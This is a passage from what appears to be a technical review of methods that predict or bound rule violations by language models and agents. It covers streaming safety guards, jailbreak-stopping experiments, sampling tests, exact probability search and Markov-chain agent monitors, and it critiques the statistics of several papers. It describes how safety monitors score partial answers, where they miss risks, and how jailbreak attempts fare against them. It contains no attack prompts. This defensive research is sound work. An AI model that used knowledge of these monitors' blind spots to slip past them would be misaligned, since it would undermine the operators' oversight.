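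The answer is exact only for the simpler model. Weng and colleagues also had to use a simple classifier that gives each token a fixed weight and multiplies the weights together, so it cannot recognize harm that depends on how words combine. Hidden Markov models are not very sensitive to context either. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "they fired the coach after just one". Changing "coach" to "employee" barely altered the hidden Markov model's predictions, although "season" is a much more likely next word in the version with "coach". The researchers addressed this by using the large model's representation of the prefix to set the probabilities of the hidden states. When used to steer generation, this version lowered average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015 and increased decoding time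 by 14 percent.

### Training a monitor on sampled endings

The output monitor ProbGuard (unrelated to a monitor for agents with the same name) still uses endings sampled from the large model itself, but all the sampling is done before deployment. Huang and colleagues trained it as follows.

1. Give the language model a harmful prompt and stop it after k tokens, where k is between 5 and 15.
2. Let the model finish the answer 16 times at a temperature of 1, writing up to 512 more tokens each time.
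3. Have a judge model label each finished answer R, with J(R) = 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.
4. Use the unsafe share as the target, c = [J(R₁) + … + J(R₁₆)] / 16.
5. For each of the first k steps, take the 50 most probable next tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. Average the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside ProbGuard), weighted by these probabilities.
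6. Train ProbGuard to predict c from the prompt and the k averaged embeddings.

Step 5 keeps information that the text lacks. If the model wrote "Sure" but had given "Sorry" nearly the same probability, ProbGuard can take that into account. Different models split text into different tokens, so the software first turns each token back into text and then splits that text into ProbGuard's tokens. One monitor can therefore work with several models without reading their activations.

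If ĉ is ProbGuard's estimate, the training loss for one prefix is

L = −[c log ĉ + (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ)]

This loss is lowest on average when ĉ equals the mean target of the prefixes that ProbGuard can't distinguish from one another. A single target based on 16 samples can be well off, but the errors tend to cancel out over many similar prefixes, so the trained monitor can be more accurate than the targets it was trained on.

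The ProbGuard monitor needs no sampling when in use. Sampling 16 endings for one answer can take more than 8,000 tokens. The largest version of ProbGuard, built on Qwen3-8B with 8 billion parameters, scored 1,000 prefixes in 36.4 seconds. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 12.8 seconds and was somewhat less accurate.

### How well calibrated the estimates are

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts from the same three safety datasets that supplied the training prompts. On PKU, one of these datasets, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.0141 and an expected calibration error of 0.0249 after ten tokens from Qwen3-8B. The best streaming guard (a monitor that scores an answer while the model is writing it) was Qwen3Guard-Stream, which had a Brier score of 0.1151 and a calibration error of 0.0979.

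Huang and colleagues claim in their abstract that ProbGuard has the best calibration in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It had the best Brier score in all nine, but the best calibration error in only eight. The exception was Llama 3 on the SEval dataset, where ProbGuard's calibration error was 0.0989, against 0.0942 for ShieldHead, a classifier that takes the model's activations as input. This exception is minor, since ShieldHead's Brier score there was about twice ProbGuard's.

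A bigger problem is that the 13 baselines had not been trained for the task. Most guards estimate whether a text is unsafe, and the first ten tokens of an answer rarely contain anything unsafe. ProbGuard was trained to predict the quantity that the test measured. One of the paper's comparisons suggests how much this matters. When Huang and colleagues trained the same monitor on the same targets but gave it only the written tokens, without the probabilities, its Brier score on Qwen3-8B was 0.0159, which achieves 98 percent of ProbGuard's improvement over Qwen3Guard-Stream. The calibration error was lower with plain tokens on Qwen3-8B (0.0179) and on Gemma 2. The probabilities helped most with Llama 3, a model that had not supplied the training data in this comparison, where they reduced the Brier score from 0.0286 to 0.0227.

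The main advance therefore seems to be ProbGuard's training target, but another monitor had used it four months earlier. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called StreamGuard on the average harmfulness of 16 sampled continuations, using only the text as input. Huang and colleagues do not cite this paper.

### Sixteen samples and small risks

To choose how many continuations to sample, Huang and colleagues compared smaller samples with a reference sample of 128 continuations per prefix. They used PKU prompts and the first ten tokens Qwen3-8B generated.

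| Continuations | Root-mean-square error | Rank correlation | Safe/unsafe decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 0.856 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.071 | 0.920 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.046 | 0.960 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.988 | 0.8% |

An error of 0.071 is about 0.005 when squared, so even a perfect forecast would have a Brier score of roughly 0.005 against targets based on 16 samples. Noise in the targets therefore accounts for more than a third of ProbGuard's score of 0.0141. The rest corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 9 percentage points in the estimated risk.

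ProbGuard's average calibration error of 2.5 points matters little if the system only has to tell a 10 percent risk from a 90 percent one, but it matters a great deal for small risks. With the costs used earlier, a system should start checking answers at a risk of about 1.5 percent, which is smaller than that error.

Sampling 16 endings directly would not solve this. If the true risk is 1 percent, all 16 will be safe with probability

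0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85

so the sample misses the risk 85 percent of the time. Even a 5 percent risk goes unseen 44 percent of the time, and the smallest estimate above zero is 1/16, or 6.25 percent. In training, the zeros and the overestimates still average out to the right value, provided that there are enough similar prefixes. A system that samples endings for one live answer has no such average to rely on, and showing that a single prompt has a low risk takes far more samples.

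Violations after the 512-token limit also don't count toward the target, and any mistakes by the judge become part of it.

### Stopping attacks after ten tokens

Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop answers to jailbreak attempts. They applied six published attack methods to 100 harmful prompts from each of two benchmarks, for a total of 1,200 attempts. Without a defense, 45.8 percent of the attempts led Qwen3-8B to write an unsafe answer. When ProbGuard could stop the answer after ten tokens, nine attempts (0.75 percent) succeeded. With Llama Guard 3, the best baseline on average, 29 succeeded.

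ProbGuard's result is strong, but each combination of attack and benchmark had only 100 prompts, and no successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. Also, none of the six attack methods was designed to evade this monitor.

The paper doesn't report how often ProbGuard would stop answers to harmless prompts. This is the most important missing figure, because a monitor that blocked everything would reduce attack success to zero. All 3,000 training prompts were harmful, so the monitor may have learned that an answer beginning "Sure, here is" is dangerous. That is often true after a harmful request but almost never after a request for a recipe. ProbGuard receives the prompt as input, so it might distinguish the two cases, but its calibration on ordinary traffic is untested.

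Huang and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to maximize F1 on held-out PKU data, so the thresholds don't account for how much harm a violation does. F1 is twice the number of violations caught, divided by the sum of the number of cases flagged and the total number of violations. Flagging one more case with risk p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. If the estimates are calibrated and the highest achievable F1 is 0.9, the threshold that achieves it is 45 percent. But with the losses used earlier and no check available, the system should stop when the risk reaches 5 percent.

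An operator who can't quantify the harm of each mistake can choose a false-alarm rate instead. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for models that reason at length about questions with no proper answer. The method tracks how often words that express uncertainty appear in the reasoning, and stops the model when they become too frequent. One version uses conformal calibration on well-posed questions to limit the chance of wrongly stopping the model at any point in its reasoning about such a question. The limit has to cover the whole text because repeated checks give many chances for a false alarm.

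### What streaming guards learn from

Any guard that scores partial answers needs labels for them, and developers have obtained these in three ways. Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers marked the first token at which an answer becomes unsafe and labelled everything before it safe, so the guard detects harm that has already appeared. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Anthropic's production system to make a prediction at every token, using a single label for each whole exchange. The labels for ProbGuard and StreamGuard come from sampled continuations.

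Using the final label for every prefix in effect estimates each prefix's risk from one sampled continuation. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks harmless openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever the answer later becomes unsafe. But if the training answers come from the guarded model in realistic proportions, the labels for "The" will average out to its true risk, although with 16 times the variance. The objection is stronger when a dataset contains far more unsafe answers than the model would write, because the average is then too high.

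Sampled targets have a similar weakness if the model that writes the continuations differs from the one being monitored. StreamGuard's continuations came from four Llama and Qwen models, so its targets describe a mixture that may not match the model the guard later monitors. The guard flagged 93.8 percent of unsafe answers in time when a Llama model wrote all the continuations, but 85.9 percent when a Qwen model did. Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the most harmful continuation as the target instead of the average. This raised timely detection from 92.6 to 95.1 percent, but it also raised false alarms on harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones from 4.5 to 6.8 percent.

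Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Judgment to Interference* that guards trained on complete answers do worse on incomplete ones. The monitor they trained for partial text reached an F1 score above 0.95, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, after seeing an average of 18 percent of the tokens.

### How early a guard can tell

Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) reads the activations of the model it protects. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3 percent within the first tenth of the text and 92.3 percent within the first fifth. A tenth of the text is usually more than ProbGuard's ten tokens. In a 500-token answer, for example, it is 50 tokens. PGuard slowed text generation by at most 2.26 percent on a 122-billion-parameter model.

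How early a guard can stop an answer depends on the test set. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its guard, which checks text sentence by sentence, read between 4.7 and 26.7 percent of an answer before its first unsafe verdict across benchmarks. StreamGuard's timing test counted a flag as timely if it came before the end of the first unsafe sentence, which was the first sentence of the answer in 91 percent of the examples.

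Early detection is probably easiest for harmful requests because the model's first words often show whether it will comply. ProbGuard was almost as accurate after five tokens (Brier score 0.0174) as after 20 (0.0157), the longest prefix Huang and colleagues tested. A wrong date in the fourth paragraph or a missing bracket at the end of a JSON file may be impossible to predict from the first 20 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about constraints on facts or format.

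*Divergent Paths* (2026) gives some evidence from outside safety. It uses a model to predict whether an AI agent will complete its task, and stops the run when the predicted probability of success or failure is at least 90 percent. On two benchmarks, this saved 20 and 16 percent of the steps, and the predictions were right in 84 and 90 percent of the stopped runs. If the probabilities were well calibrated, the predictions should have been right at least 90 percent of the time on both benchmarks. On a third benchmark, AgentClinic, the predictions were near chance at every threshold.

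### False alarms and a second look

PGuard's versions also flagged an average of 2.3 to 2.8 percent of answers in two collections of harmless text. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, and a guard catches 90 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2.5 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 90 unsafe ones and about 2,500 harmless ones, so only 3.5 percent of its flags are correct. Flag rates can be much lower for a narrower task. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic.

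A system that stops an answer because of what might follow will inevitably raise some false alarms. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that learned estimates do not usually guarantee that a discarded prefix had no good ending. Even if a system is perfectly calibrated and stops at a 5 percent risk, 95 percent of the answers stopped right at that threshold would not have broken the constraint. If stopping has serious downsides for users, the system should therefore run a further check before it stops an answer.

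*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to a streaming guard. When the guard flags a token, a second version of the same small model summarizes what is likely to come next, reasons about the whole text and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the answer only if both models classify it as unsafe. An answer about preventing overdoses, for example, can trigger the guard at the word "overdose" but still pass the second check.

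On four benchmarks of sensitive but harmless requests, the original guard wrongly blocked an average of 28.4 percent of answers, and the full system wrongly blocked 7.2 percent. The success rate of jailbreak attacks on GPT-4o also fell, from 17.2 to 12.5 percent, because the first guard was retrained. With the retrained guard alone, 12.0 percent of attacks succeeded and 28.7 percent of harmless answers were blocked. Adding the second check removed three quarters of these wrongful blocks and let through only another 0.5 percent of the attacks.

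The check runs while the model continues to write, so it adds little delay. But if the user sees the text as it is written, harmful words may appear before the check finishes. A system can avoid this by holding back the text until the check is complete, in which case the main benefit of an early flag is saving computation.

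## Bounding the violation probability of a single prompt

Sampling 16 endings cannot show that a risk is small, but a company that will send the same prompt to a model thousands of times may want to know before launch whether the prompt's violation probability is below a set limit. A test certifies the prompt if the evidence shows that the risk is within the limit, rejects it if the evidence shows that the risk is above it, and leaves it undecided if the computation runs out first.

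One way to run such a test is to sample complete answers and count violations, which gives a verdict with a small, stated chance of error. The other is to add up the exact probabilities of the model's possible answers, which gives bounds that are certain but requires access to token probabilities.

### Sampling until the evidence is clear

In chance-constrained inference, Mohandas sets a risk budget ε for the prompt, an error level δ and a maximum number of samples. The procedure is:

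1. Sample an answer, and have the checker decide whether it breaks the constraint.
2. Compute the share of violations so far, R̂, and a margin of error for n samples, r = √[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n].
3. If R̂ + r is at most ε, certify the prompt. If R̂ − r is above ε, reject it. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
4. If the samples run out, declare the prompt undecided.
5. For a certified prompt, sample one more answer and return it. Otherwise, abstain.

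An ordinary statistical test is not safe here because the procedure checks the evidence after every sample. Suppose an operator certifies a prompt when 299 answers in a row are clean. A prompt with a true risk of 1 percent passes about 5 percent of the time. If the operator starts again after each failure, up to 20 times, the same prompt passes about 64 percent of the time. An anytime-valid bound holds at all sample sizes at once, so the operator can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

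Mohandas tested the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, using short factual questions with a budget of 40 percent, an error level of 5 percent and at most 40 samples. The hard questions had no good answer, for example because they were about future events. The last column below gives the smallest average the formula in step 2 allows.

| Questions | Certified | Rejected | Average samples | Smallest possible average |
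|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 | 17 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 | 12 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 6.1 | 7 |

The reported average sample counts for easy and hard questions are too low to be possible under the printed formula. If every answer is clean, acceptance takes at least 17 samples, because the margin must fall below 0.4 and is still 0.407 after 16. If every answer is a violation, rejection takes at least 7. Using base-10 logarithms by mistake would lower these minimums to 7 and 3, which would fit the reported averages, but the error guarantee requires natural logarithms.

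The formula's second problem is that it is not guaranteed to hold at all sample sizes at once. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the estimate misses by more than r at one particular sample size. With this r, the limit is δ at one sample, δ/2 at two, δ/3 at four, δ/4 at eight and so on. The sum of these limits is infinite, so with unlimited sampling the argument cannot keep the total chance of error below δ. A sound version needs limits that shrink faster, such as δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, which add up to δ. The flaw is harmless with a 40 percent budget and a cap of 40 samples, because Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative. A prompt with a true risk of exactly 40 percent would then pass only about 0.1 percent of the time.

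Mohandas also compared the procedure with two baselines, one that answers when the model's confidence is high and one that answers when its samples agree. Both answered every question, with violation rates of 31 and 28 percent. Chance-constrained inference had no violations among the answers it returned. The method does not guarantee this, although Mohandas says it does, because the returned answer is a new, unchecked sample, and answers to a certified prompt may break the constraint up to 40 percent of the time. The paper does not give the number of questions, so the zero may reflect a small test. By the time the system certifies a prompt, it already has several answers that passed the checker, and returning one of those would be safer.

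The formulation is clear and useful because it gives each prompt its own budget and treats "undecided" as a valid result. The experiment is weak evidence that the procedure works as described.

### The price of a small budget

A budget of 40 percent is too loose for most purposes. With the costs used earlier, a system should start checking answers at a risk of about 1.5 percent. The table shows how many answers a test needs to certify a prompt with 95 percent confidence if all of them are clean.

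| Budget | Test of fixed size | Betting test | Mohandas's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 56 | 296 |
| 1% | 299 | 595 | about 32,300 |

The figures for a test of fixed size extend the earlier calculation for 16 samples. For a 1 percent budget, 0.99ⁿ first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. A budget ten times smaller takes about ten times as many samples, or about a hundred times as many with Mohandas's formula, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, because its margin shrinks only with the square root of n. The inequality allows for the most variable case, a risk of 50 percent, and rare violations vary much less than that. Mohandas prefers it because the checker may be noisy, but the exact calculation also applies to a noisy checker's verdicts, since each is still a yes or a no.

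With the betting test, checking after every sample need not require so many extra samples. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, use it to stop sampling once they can show that a model gives one particular answer more than half of the time. The test can also be adapted to a constraint. An imaginary bettor starts with a capital of 1 and, before each sample, stakes part of it on the answer being clean. The odds would be fair if the risk were exactly at the budget. If the true risk is at or above the budget, the bets at best break even on average, and by Ville's inequality the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore certify the prompt with 95 percent confidence as soon as the capital reaches 20, however many samples that takes.

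With a budget of 1 percent and half of the capital at stake each time, a clean answer multiplies the capital by

1 + 0.5 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 1.00505

and 595 clean answers raise it to 20. A violation halves the capital, which takes another 138 clean answers to make up. Larger stakes would bring the total closer to 299 but make each violation more damaging. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) applies the same inequality to the probability of a single event, which is the form that a constraint needs.

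All of these figures assume that no answer breaks the constraint. Even a prompt whose true risk is 0.5 percent, half the budget, gives 299 clean answers in a row only 22 percent of the time. The closer the true risk is to the budget, the more samples a test needs to distinguish the two.

The 95 percent confidence also applies to each prompt tested, not to the prompts that pass. If an operator tests 1,000 prompts that all exceed the budget, up to 50 could pass on average, and all of those would be certified by mistake.

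### Adding up the answers exactly

Estimating an answer's probability by sampling wastes information when the model's token probabilities are available, because software can calculate the answer's probability directly from them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier built on this idea. The description and results here follow the paper's substantial revision of November 2026.

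BEAVER arranges the possible answers in a tree. The prompt is at the root, and each branch adds one token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. The frontier is the set of points where the tree currently ends and the outcome is still unknown. At any time, the software has two bounds on the violation probability:

- The lower bound is the total probability of the answers already known to break the constraint.
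- The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the answers already known to meet it.

The difference between the two is the probability still on the frontier. (Wadhwa and colleagues state their bounds for the chance of meeting the constraint, so the figures here are 1 minus theirs.)

Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, and the answer must not contain the word "guaranteed". At each step, the software expands the most likely unresolved text by running the model once to get the next token's probabilities. For simplicity, each word here is one token.

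| Step | Text expanded | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the answer (1.00) | "Guaranteed" (0.10) breaks the rule; "Probably" (0.60) and "It's" (0.30) are unresolved | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | "Probably" (0.60) | The answer ends there (0.54) and meets the rule, or goes on (0.06) | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 3 | "It's" (0.30) | "It's guaranteed" (0.15) breaks the rule; "It's likely" (0.15) is unresolved | 0.25 | 0.46 |

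After three runs of the model, the software has bounded the violation probability between 25 and 46 percent. It can certify the prompt for a budget of 50 percent and reject it for a budget of 20 percent. For a budget of 30 percent, the prompt is still undecided, so the software would next expand "It's likely".

The search stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on model runs. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most likely text first reaches the tolerance in the fewest possible runs, because any search of this kind has to expand every unresolved text above the tolerance, and this one expands no others.

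However, the tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved text, not their total. In an example from the paper, the search meets a tolerance of 8 percent after eight runs, but the violation probability could still be anywhere from 9 to 42 percent. The proof also doesn't show that this order is the fastest way to decide whether a prompt is within its budget. In tests on insecure code with Qwen3-4B, a rule that favored branches where it had already found violations certified 73 of 300 prompts, compared with 54 for the standard rule, but it needed 30 percent more runs.

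The abstract of the first version, which ICLR 2026 lists as *Beaver*, limits the method to prefix-closed constraints, where no later token can repair a violation. A ban on a word is prefix-closed because the word stays in the answer, but a requirement for valid JSON is not, because an unfinished object can become valid when the model writes the last bracket. The revised version drops this limit by applying the checker to complete answers. It checks unfinished answers only where a violation would be permanent, which saves time because the software can discard every continuation of an answer that fails.

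### How many prompts the search could decide

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. In the privacy task, an answer broke the constraint if it contained a real email address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. In the coding task, an answer broke the constraint if it matched a rule for insecure C or C++ code, and in the toxicity task, if a classifier gave any part of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The researchers put each request into a context designed to provoke violations, so the results do not describe ordinary use.

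A prompt counted as risky if its violation probability was certain to exceed 10 percent, and as safe if that probability was certain to be below 10 percent. Each task has 1,500 results in total across the five models.

| Task | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Risky prompts found, relative to sampling | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 768 | 641 | 91 (6%) | about equal | 19 |
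| Insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 (46%) | 1.2 times | 1,139 |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 (21%) | 7.6 times | 538 |

A model's results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on another. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, 54 out of 300, but had 103 for insecure code. Gemma 3 12B had 281 for toxicity and 117 for insecure code.

The abstract's figure of 7.6 applies only to toxicity and depends on an unusual sampling baseline. This baseline adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers it draws and ignores how often violations occur. If it draws ten answers, all different and all toxic, and each has a probability of 0.1 percent, its lower bound on the risk is only 1 percent. A statistical test would already reject the prompt, because all ten samples were violations.

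For prompts with a very high risk, testing a few sampled answers would also take fewer model runs than BEAVER. On toxicity, the average violation probability for Gemma 3 12B was between 68 and 97 percent, and BEAVER's search took 595 model runs per prompt. Suppose an operator instead samples ten answers of at most 32 tokens, which takes at most 320 runs, and rejects the prompt if at least four break the constraint. A prompt with a risk of 10 percent would fail this test only 1.3 percent of the time, and one with a risk of 70 percent would fail it 99 percent of the time. Unlike sampling, the search gives bounds that are certain to hold. It was also far more efficient on the privacy task, where a few answers have most of the probability and it needed a thirteenth as many runs as the baseline.

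An operator could also combine the two methods by searching first and then sampling only from the unresolved branches. In the parcel example, the search found violations with a total probability of 25 percent and left 21 percent unresolved. To show that the total risk is below 30 percent, the operator has to show that less than about 24 percent of the unresolved part breaks the rule, which takes 12 samples with no violations. Sampling whole answers would take hundreds of samples, because the operator would have to distinguish a risk of just over 25 percent from one of 30 percent.

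Some prompts remain undecided partly because computation is limited. Wadhwa and colleagues reran Qwen3-4B on the coding task with different tolerances and much more computation.

| Tolerance | Undecided, out of 300 | Average gap between the bounds | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 176 | 39 points | 219 |
| 0.1% | 143 | 25 points | 1,161 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 15 points | 6,126 |

A budget of 1 percent would leave many more prompts undecided than the 10 percent used in the tests. To save memory, the software drops very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. The dropped probability averaged 2.4 percent of the total for insecure code and 1.8 percent for toxicity. A prompt with that much dropped probability can't be certified for a budget of 1 percent, even if every answer the search examined was clean.

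The results also depend on the sampling settings. The main tests used the model's unmodified probabilities. When the researchers verified Qwen3-4B on the coding task with a lower temperature and only the most likely tokens allowed, as many deployed systems do, the number of undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9 and the number of model runs fell from 1,134 to 305. The number of risky prompts barely changed, from 103 to 102. The result applies only to the settings verified, so an operator should run the search with the settings that users will get.

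### Long answers and rare violations

The answers in these tests were short, limited to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other two tasks. Longer answers are much harder because probability spreads over more versions of the text. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.9, a 32-token answer has a probability of 3.4 percent, while a 200-token answer has a probability of less than one in a billion, far below any practical tolerance.

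For permanent violations, long answers make it harder to certify a prompt than to reject it. The software can sometimes recognize a violation after a few tokens and count every continuation as a violation, but it can't count an answer as clean until the answer ends. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this with two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers sampled chains for toxic requests and searched the possible answers after each one. When a chain from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended with a decision to refuse, the search could certify the answer as safe in only 1 of 301 cases, because a refusal can take so many forms. With a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the search could certify 45 of 103.

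The reasoning is too long to search. For the DeepSeek model, 9 of 10 coding prompts were risky after some reasoning chains and safe after others, so the bounds for one chain are weak evidence of the prompt's overall risk. An operator would have to sample many chains, which brings back the statistical uncertainty that exact search was meant to remove.

Some methods look only for a lower bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones, using the model's activations to pick the most promising branches. The lower bound is the sum of the exact probabilities of the harmful answers found, so choosing branches badly slows the search but can't make the bound wrong. In tests on a few harmful requests with a limit of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the risk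 could be anywhere from zero to an upper bound of 4 to 28 percent. The search usually proved that the risk was above zero, but its lower bounds were at most about one in a million.

Such a result can disprove a claim that a model never gives a harmful answer, and the examples it finds can be used in training. It can't show that a prompt is safe, and a bound of one in a million doesn't help an operator who accepts a risk of up to 1 percent. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method and ran it with two models on 50 coding and 50 toxicity prompts. It showed that 51 of the 200 prompt-model pairs were risky, compared with 92 for BEAVER.

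Lower bounds are more informative when the violation is copying from the training data, because a model gives memorized text a high probability at every token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give a model 50 tokens from a training document and compute a lower bound on the chance that it writes the next 50 with at most five token edits. Their search keeps the 20 most likely partial texts at each step and adds up the exact probabilities of the close copies among the final candidates. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a 0.1 percent risk by sampling would take about 100,000. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14 percent chance of producing an exact copy and at least a 72 percent chance of producing a close one. With Llama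 2 70B, 1,606 passages of the book reached a 0.1 percent chance of copying only when close copies were counted. The search can also give an upper bound, but Cooper and colleagues say it is often loose, so a low lower bound doesn't show that a passage is safe from copying.

### Testing before release and in live use

Wadhwa and colleagues designed BEAVER for testing a model before release, and its running times suit that purpose. Each coding or toxicity prompt took about two minutes with 32 prompts running at once, and a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model. Privacy prompts took 3.5 seconds each. For toxicity, the classifier took up 73 percent of the time, since it had to score every point in the tree.

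A system could run the search while a user waits only if it had access to the model's token probabilities, a very fast checker and answers of a few tokens, such as a category or a tool name. Even with the favorable sampling settings, the coding task took 305 model runs per prompt, almost ten times the 32 needed to write the longest answer allowed. If the checker is fast enough to examine hundreds of partial answers, it is usually simpler to run it on the one answer the system is about to send.

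Exact search is more practical for prompts that many users share. An operator can verify a fixed prompt once and rely on the result until the model, the prompt or the sampling settings change. But if the prompt includes text from the user, each new message changes the prompt, and the earlier bound no longer applies.

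## Predicting rule violations by agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Its prompt changes at every step, so a bound on the risk of one prompt covers very little of the task. Small risks also add up, as they do when one answer has to meet several constraints. If each of 100 independent steps has a 1 percent chance of breaking a constraint, the chance of at least one violation is

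1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

To keep the risk of a violation at 1 percent over a 100-step task, the risk at each step would have to be about 0.01 percent. For the same risk per step, the risk over the whole task is lower if violations tend to occur in the same runs.

Some violations come from a series of steps that each look harmless. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records, saves them to a working file and emails the team a summary that includes the raw data. Checking each step separately would probably miss the violation. The email can't be unsent, so a warning is useful only before the agent sends it.

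### From past runs to a probability

*ProbGuard: Proactive Runtime Monitoring for LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Prediction* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses records of an agent's past runs to predict whether the agent will reach an unsafe state. This monitor is unrelated to the output monitor of the same name.

1. An expert lists yes-or-no facts about the situation and defines which combinations are unsafe. For a household robot, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least ten minutes.
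2. Software turns each past run into a sequence of states, where a state is one combination of answers.
3. The software counts how often each state follows each other state and converts the counts into probabilities. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.
4. A model checker, a program that tests a formal model against a stated requirement, computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from each starting state.
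5. During a new run, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt, halts the agent or calls a person.

Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. At each step, nothing changes with probability 0.80, the robot switches the stove off with probability 0.17, and it leaves unsafely with probability 0.03. If switching the stove off ends the danger, the eventual risk r satisfies

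r = 0.80r + 0.03, so r = 0.03/0.20 = 15 percent

The chance of staying safe is 85 percent, so a monitor with a 90 percent threshold intervenes, even though the risk at the next step is only 3 percent.

The result depends on how far ahead the monitor looks. Over the next three steps the risk is 7.3 percent, so a monitor with the same threshold would do nothing. If the robot can switch the stove on again and the task never ends, the eventual risk is 100 percent, because a risk that keeps recurring eventually leads to a violation. The chain therefore needs either a safe ending, such as a finished task, or a time limit. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a chain without a safe ending and found that every state was certain to lead to a violation, so they used the risk over the next few steps instead.

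### What thirty runs can show

An agent may never have made a certain unsafe move in the recorded runs, but that doesn't make the move impossible. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues allow for this with Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible:

P(next state) = (times observed + 1) / (visits + number of possible transitions)

Suppose the records contain 30 visits to the stove state. Nothing changed in 25 of them, the robot switched the stove off in 5, and it never left unsafely. Smoothing adds one to each of the three transition counts, so the estimated probability per step is 1/33, or about 3 percent, for an unsafe departure and 6/33 for switching the stove off. The eventual risk is therefore 1/7, or about 14 percent. A monitor set to intervene when the probability of staying safe is below 90 percent would do so here, even though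 the records contain no unsafe departure. With 300 visits in the same proportions, the eventual risk would be only about 2 percent. Without smoothing, it would be zero in both cases. That is too optimistic for 30 visits, which are compatible with a true probability of unsafe departure of up to about 10 percent per step.

The paper includes a formal guarantee that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one, with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household agent. For driving, the paper's second test case, 185 to 1,016 runs are enough, but only for a weaker guarantee and without smoothing. The experiments used 30 runs for each household task or driving scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the results. Even if it did, an error of 10 points would be too large for an operator who wants to act at a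 risk of 5 percent.

Smoothing is impractical for driving because a car stays in the same state more than 99.9 percent of the time and moves to any given other state with a probability below 0.001 percent. As in the stove example, the eventual risk is a ratio of the probabilities of leaving the state in different ways. Because these probabilities are so small, a tiny error in one of them can change the ratio greatly.

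The guarantee also assumes that the expert chose the right facts. With the three facts above, a robot that left the stove on one minute ago is in the same state as one that left it on nine minutes ago, so the monitor gives both the same risk. The expert could add a fact such as "away for at least five minutes", but each new fact can double the number of states, which leaves fewer observations per state. For traffic rules with a deadline, the researchers added a countdown to the state.

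### Warning time on the road

The driving tests used Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The results therefore show that the method can work on a complex system, but they are weak evidence about language-model agents. The table shows how many seconds before a violation the warning came, on average. Each threshold is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, so a higher threshold is stricter.

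| Violation | 30% threshold | 50% threshold | 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
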